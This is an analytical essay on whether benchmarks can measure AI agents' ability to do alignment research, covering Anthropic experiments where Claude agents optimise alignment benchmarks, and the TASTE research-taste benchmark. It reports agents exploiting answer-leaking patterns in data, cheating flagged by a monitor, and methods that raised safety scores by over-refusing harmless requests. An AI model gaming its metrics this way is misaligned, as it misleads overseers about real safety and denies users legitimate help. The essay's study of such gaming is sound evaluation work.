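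Reviewing a whole research paper would cover more stages of research, but the scores are unreliable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one project in which model reviewers gave generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another project, the share of generated papers judged comparable to human work ranged from 14 to 82 percent, depending on which model judged them.

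People can pick up more by reading agents' work closely. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the agents' logs and code and saw that the agents started with marketable claims, then dropped them in favour of negative results. That is good research judgment, and no score required it. Two cases aren't enough to rank systems, though.

The total also depends on what "safety benchmark" means. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) analyses 40 core benchmarks and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) analyses 80, but these test whether agents behave safely, not whether they can do safety research. By design, the second survey excludes benchmarks of agents' ability to perform security or safety tasks. A broader list would add benchmarks for the hypothesis stage. For example, the survey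 *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) includes IdeaBench (2024), which tests the quality of research ideas but isn't specific to safety.

Inventories can also have a measurability bias. Desai and colleagues excluded any benchmark that needed human scoring so they could automate their study. Arb Research tried to include early-stage ideas in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* but acknowledges that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Tests of judgment are more likely than most to need human graders or to stay informal, so some of the gaps in the table may reflect how people look for benchmarks.

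### Whether the gap reflects a young field

Early benchmarks in any field tend to cover whatever their designers can score, so the research stages that now lack benchmarks may gain them over time. Replication benchmarks have already moved from rerunning released code to rebuilding methods without it. Interpretability benchmarks used to test whether a method could locate a circuit, and Khan and colleagues present theirs as the first to test whether an agent can explain one.

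Health research offers a more direct precedent for scoring how well agents draw conclusions from evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) checks agents' conclusions against expert reviews, 185 of them in its September 2026 update. Agents still do this badly. The best agent's F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.411, up from 0.337 when the benchmark began.

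Rising scores are weaker evidence for the counter-view. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that an older model's result is little evidence of what a newer one can do. That is a good reason not to read much into the AuditBench figures, since the investigator was the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5. But higher scores on research stages that already have many benchmarks still leave the stages without benchmarks unmeasured.

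The medical precedent also depends on having expert conclusions worth copying. Medical reviewers can often draw on trials that measured what happened to patients. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of experts judging models safe or dangerous and later learning whether those judgments were correct. The field's youth is therefore a good explanation for thin coverage of hypotheses and interpretation, where designers can build in known answers, but it explains thin coverage of the final safety judgment less convincingly.

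Even there, designers could probably score part of the task. They could mix unaltered models into a benchmark like AuditBench and ask the agent for the probability *p* that a given model has a planted behaviour. The penalty could be (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the model has a planted behaviour and 0 if not. This would penalise both false alarms and false reassurance. An agent could do well and still misjudge a model with dangerous behaviour that nobody had planted.

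## Agents that optimise alignment benchmarks: two Anthropic experiments

Two experiments at Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what happens when a piece of safety research has a score. In both, people chose a problem and a metric for it. Claude agents then spent days raising the score, and raised it much further than human researchers had. It is harder to say how much of each gain carried over to tests that the agents weren't optimising.

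### Learning from a weak teacher

The first experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one by giving it imperfect labels to learn from, much as people might have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses.

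The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent posted its findings to a forum that the others could read.

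The difference is large, but the researchers and the agents didn't work under quite the same conditions. The researchers adapted published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked 800 hours in total, compared with about 112 for two people working eight-hour days. And the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they partly chose methods by their results on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set work more like a validation set (data for choosing between methods), which probably makes 0.97 somewhat too high.

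The agents' success depended partly on a small human contribution. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. Anthropic reports that their PGR in that run was almost triple the researchers' 0.23, but well short of the 0.97 reached with the suggestions.

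In development runs, more detailed instructions led to worse results. Agents with a fixed workflow rushed from plan to full experiment, while agents without one tended to test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment first. This is a form of research judgment that the score could reflect here, because time saved on bad ideas went into better ones. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm this pattern at full scale.

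### Maths, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, judging solutions to maths and coding problems. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

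The test on a production model went badly. Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this test as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It works in four steps:

1. The strong model, before any training, compares each pair of responses under several prompts and in both orders.
2. The method uses these comparisons and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each pair.
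3. It combines the two sources by Bayes' rule into a probability that each response is the better one, and trains the student on those probabilities.
4. The student's own predictions then feed into a new estimate, and the cycle runs twice.

The gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system was half a point, which was within the noise. The comparisons in the first step were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these comparisons poorly, because they made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

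The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect had vanished outside the lab. That is accurate for this method, but a single attempt is little evidence of how often such methods transfer. I find another observation in the technical report more worrying. On the maths and coding tasks, some agents found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being right. Methods that used these patterns also did well on a separate set of harder problems, even though testing on a separate set is a standard way to catch overfitting. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

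### Ten failures and one combined score

Chen and colleagues moved from one problem to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user), compliance with jailbreaks and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was used to train a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.

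Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For a benchmark *b*, the agents' result was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent, of the gap.

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for *k* benchmarks is the *k*th root of their product. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of about 0.43. If any fraction is zero, the score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing the easiest benchmark and ignoring the rest.

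In a follow-up test, a team of agents optimised a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing). Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks of the same failure, it closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, the negative figure meaning that training made the model worse. Three teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

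With several benchmarks per failure, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. They closed 82 percent in the main run on deception. A monitoring model flagged cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts across all ten failures, and none of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

### Tests the agents could not see

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the larger models improved too. These results are much better evidence than the score itself, and better than anything in the weak-to-strong experiment.

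Passing the hidden benchmark is evidence of only one kind of generalisation, because that benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. The researchers deliberately left out lying on instruction, which uses a different mechanism. They wanted to test whether a fix works in new situations, which is reasonable, but a model could pass and still be deceptive in other ways.

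The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The agents' best methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points on the leaderboard.

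| | Untrained model | Bottom 1% of methods | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The top methods improved safety only slightly more than the middle ones, and for deception the audit detected no further improvement. The worst deception method made the model less safe, although its score was slightly positive. There were only four methods per failure, so the small gain from middle to top could mean that the benchmarks no longer gave useful guidance, that small models can't get much safer in 30 minutes of training, or that progress continued too slowly to detect. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. But an agent that spends most of its run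 climbing the top half of a leaderboard may be improving the score without making the model safer.

### What the checks on side effects caught

A safety score can also rise because a model has become less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, school-level maths or instruction-following. This check ruled out a collapse, but the samples were so small that a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

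The clearest case comes from two longer runs on much larger models, in which twelve agents worked for a week on ten failures at once. For these runs, the researchers added a check for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.61 out of 100. Another scored 48.02 but failed the over-refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 methods rejected in that run.

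Without the check, the agents' best result would have been more than twice as high and the model would have been worse at its job. The researchers had expected this, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They had to foresee the problem themselves before the run started, and there would have been no check for a side effect they didn't expect.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

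To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

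Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not iterate. They wrote down a method for someone else to implement, while the agents could see each result and try again. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Where every human idea scored zero, the agents only had to beat zero, and where the best human idea had failed the capability checks, they had to beat its safety score. A researcher who saw either result would presumably have changed a setting and rerun the experiment. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

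The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is too high on average, because picking the top score favours methods that got lucky. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points above the true value. Noise of this size couldn't explain the larger gaps, but it matters where the two sides' scores are close.

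On deception, the agents' results were closer to the human researchers' than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic reports that six researchers' proposals closed 20 percent of the gap on average, compared with 85 percent for the agents across several runs. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Both had the same core idea, training the model to give the answer it would honestly give without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except for whether a planted statement was true, which taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

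I think the experiment mostly shows the value of fast, cheap iteration. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and say the result supports their division of labour between people and agents.

### Human direction after the benchmark is fixed

Chen and colleagues tested whether a human idea might still be useful as a starting point. They ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea to begin from and 30 times without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it. Both sets of runs reached similar scores.

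Once the failure, the benchmarks, the target model and the rules are in place, it doesn't seem to matter much whether a person or an agent picks the first method. This is evidence that agents don't need human judgment for that kind of decision. But all the runs began with a survey of the published literature, which contains many human ideas, so the experiment tested only the value of adding one more human idea to them.

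As with other benchmarks of research, people made the earlier decisions, such as whether sycophancy is worth working on. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test drew out the intended behaviour. They also picked target models with substantial room to improve. Much of the project's judgment therefore went into making the problem suitable for agents, and the scores measured what the agents did afterwards.

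In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human directions helped by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing. Chen and colleagues tested for the same effect by giving five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. They measured variety with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of recent attempts that belong to method family *i*. H is 0 bits if every attempt belongs to one family and 3 bits if eight families are equally common. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and later in the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits.

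It isn't clear why variety helped in one experiment but not the other. The later agents ran on a newer model, began with a literature survey, and worked on a different problem. Any of these differences could be the reason.

### How repeated runs converge

The agents in the main runs also converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both techniques were already prominent in the literature. On two of the alignment failures, though, the agents switched to another technique when it started to score better.

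If 98 percent of 150 attempts belong to one family, only about three test anything else. This limits how far running many attempts can make up for a lack of research taste, which Anthropic suggested it might do. Scores kept rising anyway, and Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. But refining a method that suits the benchmark should produce good scores whether or not a better method exists.

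Two extra runs, in which the agents could train a method only if another model judged it sufficiently surprising, help to separate these possibilities. On power seeking, the new method scored about the same as the old one but was far safer in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, the new method scored higher but did worse in the audit, and was only slightly better than the untrained model. There was only one run of each kind, so I wouldn't conclude much about novelty, but the results show that a benchmark score can miss a large improvement or favour the method that behaves worse.

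Outside safety research, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs in *Beneath the Diff*. They let agents edit training code or prompts for 500 rounds on four language-model tasks, keeping the changes that improved a score. The agents edited different lines of code throughout, but the number of different kinds of edit, grouped by purpose, fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the gains on the optimised score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests.

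Some of that difference would exist without any overfitting, because an agent that improved a model's arithmetic was partly judged on how well the model answered science questions, and one wouldn't expect the whole gain to carry over. But the difference grew as the edits became more alike, which is harder to explain that way. He and colleagues also reduced the difference by favouring neglected kinds of edit, rejecting near-duplicates and undoing recent changes when a second test stopped improving along with the first. This brought the gains on untouched test data much closer to the gains on the score without slowing the agents much.

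Runs that don't share information may settle on different ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started the same agent eight times on one programming problem, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. In each run, the agent tended to keep refining the approach it had picked early, even with plenty of computing budget left. Chen and colleagues' agents shared a leaderboard and a literature survey, which may be why they converged on the same methods.

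Cai and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. At intervals, they made four copies of the agent, each with its files but not its conversation history, let each copy work for a while, and continued with the best one. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this gave an average score of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run with the same budget. The tasks all had reliable scores, so the remedy helps an agent find a better solution to a problem that somebody has already made measurable. The improvement also means that one failed run is poor evidence that agents can't solve a problem.

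### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Small open models are convenient to experiment on, but developers will want to know whether agents can align the next frontier model. Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to align. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

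Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

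This is an impressive result for so little data, and it came from a model weaker than the one it was training. But Petri was both the target and the final test, so the 65 percent lacks the kind of independent check that supported the earlier results. Anthropic's announcement calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, which is true only for these ten failures. Production training has to deal with many others, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning a model might go through afterwards.

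### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

The revised paper makes narrower claims than the first version. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revision replaces this with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". Its title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and its abstract now describes the researchers' proposals as "one-shot methods".

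These small edits matter for the measurability bias argument. Fallible people chose the benchmarks and decided what counted as a pass, so calling the result objective hid much judgment. The term "well-characterized" also limits the evidence to failures that somebody has already noticed, defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly because work on them is safer to automate than hard-to-supervise tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues warn that undetected errors could produce false confidence.

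When a failure is new or rare, the agents have no benchmark score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest ways to get a benchmark sooner. One is to train a model on the record of earlier generations of AI systems to predict which failures the next generation will have. Another is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Both would extend the range of work that can be scored, though the first relies on future failures resembling past ones, and the second relies on someone noticing the failure.

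Their other concern is speed. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and observing them reliably may take many such runs. If evaluating one method took three days, testing 150 methods would take 450 days in sequence, or 90 days split between five agents. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

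That would be a problem for differential acceleration even if every alignment failure eventually had a good benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which experiments will work, so that agents spend their long runs on the most promising ideas. They also want agents to get better at deciding what to try first and when to stop an experiment early. These decisions require research judgment, which becomes more important as experiments take longer to produce results.

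## Testing models on the choice of research directions

The second half of premise 2 is that benchmarks cannot readily score judgment. Choosing what to study is a good case for checking this claim. No test or proof can show which of two proposed projects is better, so a benchmark of this skill needs a proxy for the right answer. Researchers have tried experts' preferences, the experiments that published papers went on to run, and how quickly papers gather citations.

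### How TASTE turns preferences into labels

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and the proposals describe projects that its fellows might carry out. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They collected 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to a question that could have prompted it, such as why defences against prompt injection do well in tests and then fail against new attacks. After discarding weak questions and adding some of their own, Baig and colleagues had 45. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a series of automated filters cut these to three, or 135 in total.
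2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals. Four of them read each group of three and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
3. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and each person then revised their own scores.
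4. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which reduced the set from 166 pairs to 92.

Baig and colleagues checked these labels against scores from researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who set the label. The outside scores favoured the same proposal as the label in 77 percent of the 85 pairs for which they gave a clear preference.

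### What the filter keeps

Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on 53 percent of preferences, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was 68 percent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion.

Agreement across all confidence levels was 49 percent after discussion, slightly lower than before. It rose from 59 to 68 percent for strong-confidence preferences and fell for the others. Talking to a colleague may have helped people notice which of their opinions were well founded. However, the 68 percent figure comes from a small sample, since only 65 of the 353 preferences between proposals for the same question had strong confidence after discussion.

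The two-point rule removed even more. It kept 147 of the 914 strong-confidence preferences between proposals for different questions, and agreement rose from 64 to 79 percent.

The remaining pairs are therefore ones on which somebody had a firm opinion and saw a large difference in quality. They also come from a narrow part of safety research. All the proposals are for experiments that one or two people could run in four months, so none involves choosing a long-term strategy or assessing a conceptual argument. The automated filters also favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues found that this improved quality but made the proposals less novel. The benchmark was built for the hard-to-check part of safety research, but it tests the clearer cases within it. The filter would remove a pair of research agendas that experts disagreed about, even though good judgment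 between them could be very valuable.

Baig and colleagues deliberately looked for cases where people agree. They argue that human judgment has to serve as ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, and that where people disagree, it is unclear what the truth should be. This is a reasonable defence, because a model's score would mean very little if other experts matched the labels only half the time. The clear cases also set a minimum requirement, since a model that can't tell a strong proposal from one that experts consider two points weaker probably shouldn't be choosing between two good ones.

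### How much a score of 60 percent shows

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, which Baig and colleagues call "narrowly above chance". The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 0.051. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 50 to 70 percent, so it just includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. If anything, the interval should be wider, because the formula is for independent pairs and these pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

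The result is weaker still because it is the best of 19 models' scores. If all 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60 percent on average. The actual scores have a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 points expected from guessing. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 percent, while the much newer Opus 5 scored 51 percent.

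There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 percent at its low reasoning setting to 60 percent at the highest, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But both formats used the same 92 pairs, and a 12-point gain is only 11 pairs.

The researchers' 77 percent is also an estimate, with an interval of roughly 68 to 86 percent. Their lead over Fable 5 is probably real on the full benchmark, but it is less clear after removing four proposals that each appear ten times. On the remaining 52 pairs, the researchers scored about 70 percent and Fable 5 scored 62 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from noise with so few pairs.

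The comparison also isn't quite equal, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Without discussion, the researchers hardly agreed with one another. More accurately, models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, and models might improve if they could discuss them too.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Researchers and models were instructed to judge each proposal on its merits, regardless of how directly it answered the question. Models did this poorly when two proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 31 percent of those pairs right when it could see the question and 47 percent when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

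Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51, depending on the model) but only weakly with the models' own preferences. The models apparently recognised a quality that the researchers valued but gave it little weight when choosing. This is more hopeful for automation than the headline score, because changing how much weight a model gives to a quality it already recognises is probably easier than teaching it to recognise a new one.

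A large AI developer could easily produce a more precise version of the benchmark. Going by the schedule, scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each final pair. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 independent pairs, or a few hundred hours at the same rate. The small sample is therefore a weak reason to think that judgment can't be benchmarked, and the possibility that the labels are wrong is a better one.

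### Expert agreement as ground truth

When two experts independently prefer the same proposal, their agreement is evidence that the preference is more than one person's whim. It doesn't show that researchers would have learned more from the preferred project, because experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether.

The correct answers in TASTE come from ten researchers. One supplied the answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and another supplied 27. On 16 pairs, most outside scores favoured the other proposal over the one counted as correct. All ten researchers came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and a research centre called Constellation, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' views may not be representative of the field.

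The recorded discussions suggest that more care could remove only part of the disagreement. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably resolve most of these. But 23 percent came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A later experiment might settle a disagreement about how well a technique generalises, but not one about how much novelty is worth.

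Baig and colleagues also describe an informal blind trial that shows how unreliable quick expert selection can be. In December 2025, they generated 40 proposals with a different system and entered the two they thought best in a real selection round for the fellowship, without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. No one noticed that a model was involved. Baig and colleagues interpret the trial partly as a sign that models can produce good proposals and partly as evidence of the limits of human review under time pressure. It also shows that experienced researchers can disagree widely about the same proposal.

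One could test the labels by doing both projects in a pair and seeing which was more useful. This would be slow, and the outcome would need interpreting, since a well-run project can fail to find anything and still have been the right choice.

### Published papers and citations as answer keys

A benchmark can use what researchers actually did instead of asking experts for their opinions. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.8 divided each of four recent alignment papers into a main finding and the follow-up results that supported or extended it, then removed all the follow-ups, which made up most of the experiments. Seven models proposed up to 64 experiments each, and Opus 4.8 judged whether any of them matched a hidden one. A matching proposal had to vary the same thing in the same way, but it could predict the wrong result.

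Together, the models recovered all eight hidden results from one paper, but only two of seven from another. The second paper was about a model that misbehaves only when something in the prompt resembles its harmful training data. The models suggested the obvious extensions, such as changing the proportion of harmful data. Five of the seven hidden results concerned inoculation prompting, which means training a model on bad examples while telling it to behave badly, so that it will behave well without the instruction. No model suggested a link to inoculation prompting, even with 64 attempts.

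This could mean that the researchers had an insight that models lack. But the models also proposed sensible experiments that weren't in the paper, such as measuring how closely a prompt must resemble the training data to trigger the bad behaviour. These proposals received no credit because the answer key included only what one team had done.

A researcher who was building a similar test criticised this one. According to the original results, two models had memorised one of the papers, although one of those models was released before the paper. The test's designers accepted that their check was poor and replaced it. The critic was more worried about the small number of papers and repeated runs, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. The critic also doubted that most papers have one main finding with a predictable set of follow-ups. It is hard to grade a model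 for picking a different direction from the paper's when researchers could justifiably have chosen many. The critic's own test focuses on experiments that a team would have to run before anyone should believe its main claim.

The scoring rule also doesn't penalize bad suggestions, so a model that proposes 64 experiments and gets five matches scores higher than one that proposes four and gets three. A team with limited computing power would much prefer the second model. Because models are given the main finding, the test measures how well they plan the rest of a project that somebody else chose.

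TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite among earlier attempts to measure research taste, compares models' rankings of research ideas with a ranking by citations. Its designers collected papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, kept 38, and ranked them by citation velocity, the average number of new citations per month over the first 15 months. Models then saw short descriptions of the ideas, two at a time, and chose the more promising one. Their rankings were derived from these choices.

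Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at this, even when the prompt told them to maximise citations and ignore everything else. Those models are old, and a short description may leave out the details that made a method work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often gave hints about the results, its score rose to 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match.

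Citation velocity is easy to collect and doesn't require experts, but it would be a poor guide to safety research. TastyBench favours it partly because it rewards practical improvements that other researchers can quickly adopt. Researchers can usually demonstrate such improvements on a benchmark. An argument that a popular safety technique will fail on more capable models may be much more important but attract fewer citations, at least until the technique fails. A developer who trained agents to choose projects by citation velocity could strengthen the measurability bias that a test of judgment was supposed to correct.

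### What happens over a whole project

In all these tests, the model makes its choice at a single moment, but researchers keep making choices throughout a project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* followed agents through six days of work. A team led from Princeton took the central questions of two conference submissions that were not yet published and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

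The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they were impressed by the literature reviews. The agents also did all the engineering without help.

The agents made poor decisions about what to do with early results. They tended to begin with their most ambitious hypothesis, test it on a small or artificial dataset, and drop it when the result was weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that no good method could exist. One reviewer called it a huge leap to draw that conclusion from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

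Both papers remained poor despite feedback. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them in with minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in roughly fifteen rounds of review, yet neither agent started over. The Princeton team suggests that models may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. The team can't confirm this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

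This is better evidence about research judgment than any of the multiple-choice tests, but there isn't much of it. The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Several members of the team were already known to doubt that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves without people, and the team acknowledges that this could have influenced its interpretation. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, but it couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted that model's abilities in AI research.

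If the pattern holds, a high score on TASTE could be misleading. An agent might choose well between two written proposals and still abandon the better one after a badly designed experiment.

### When human direction makes a difference

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding what to measure, which is particularly relevant to measurability bias. They asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for other research agents, and varied how much direction people gave it. Over ten rounds, the agent saw how well two models did on its tasks and tried to make the tasks harder. Separate model judges rejected versions that were broken, impossible or pointless.

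Without any direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a benchmark too easy to be of much use, on which Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100. In another run, a person told the agent in one sentence to test whether models can tell if a reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism, and Muse Spark scored 84. When the agent had a detailed specification and a selected collection of sources, Muse Spark's score fell to 43.5. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in building the benchmarks, scored 98, 83 and 66 on the three, in the same order.

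Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a "pivotal role", especially in coming up with ideas. The finding applies only to building benchmarks, and even there the evidence is limited. The detailed directions came with the sources, so the improvement may be due as much to the sources as to the judgment behind the directions. Only one run had no direction. Difficulty is a limited measure of a benchmark's worth, and the judges that assessed its usefulness ran on the same model as the agent that built it.

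Graveyard Bench, one of this project's benchmarks, partly tests the choice of research directions. A model proposes an idea, and the benchmark checks whether earlier work has already shown it to be a dead end, using records such as those of medical treatments that later trials overturned. Opus 5 scored 84 on the harder version. Avoiding known dead ends is a useful part of research judgment, and the benchmark scores it fairly objectively, but it only works in fields that keep good records of their failures.

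These results are probably compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, because those agents already had a score that showed whether each method worked and could try about 150 methods. Suppose that each of an agent's ideas has a 5 percent chance of being good, and each of a researcher's has a 20 percent chance. With one attempt, the researcher is four times as likely to succeed. If both can make 100 independent attempts and a reliable score identifies the good ideas, the agent succeeds more than 99 percent of the time and the researcher's advantage almost disappears.

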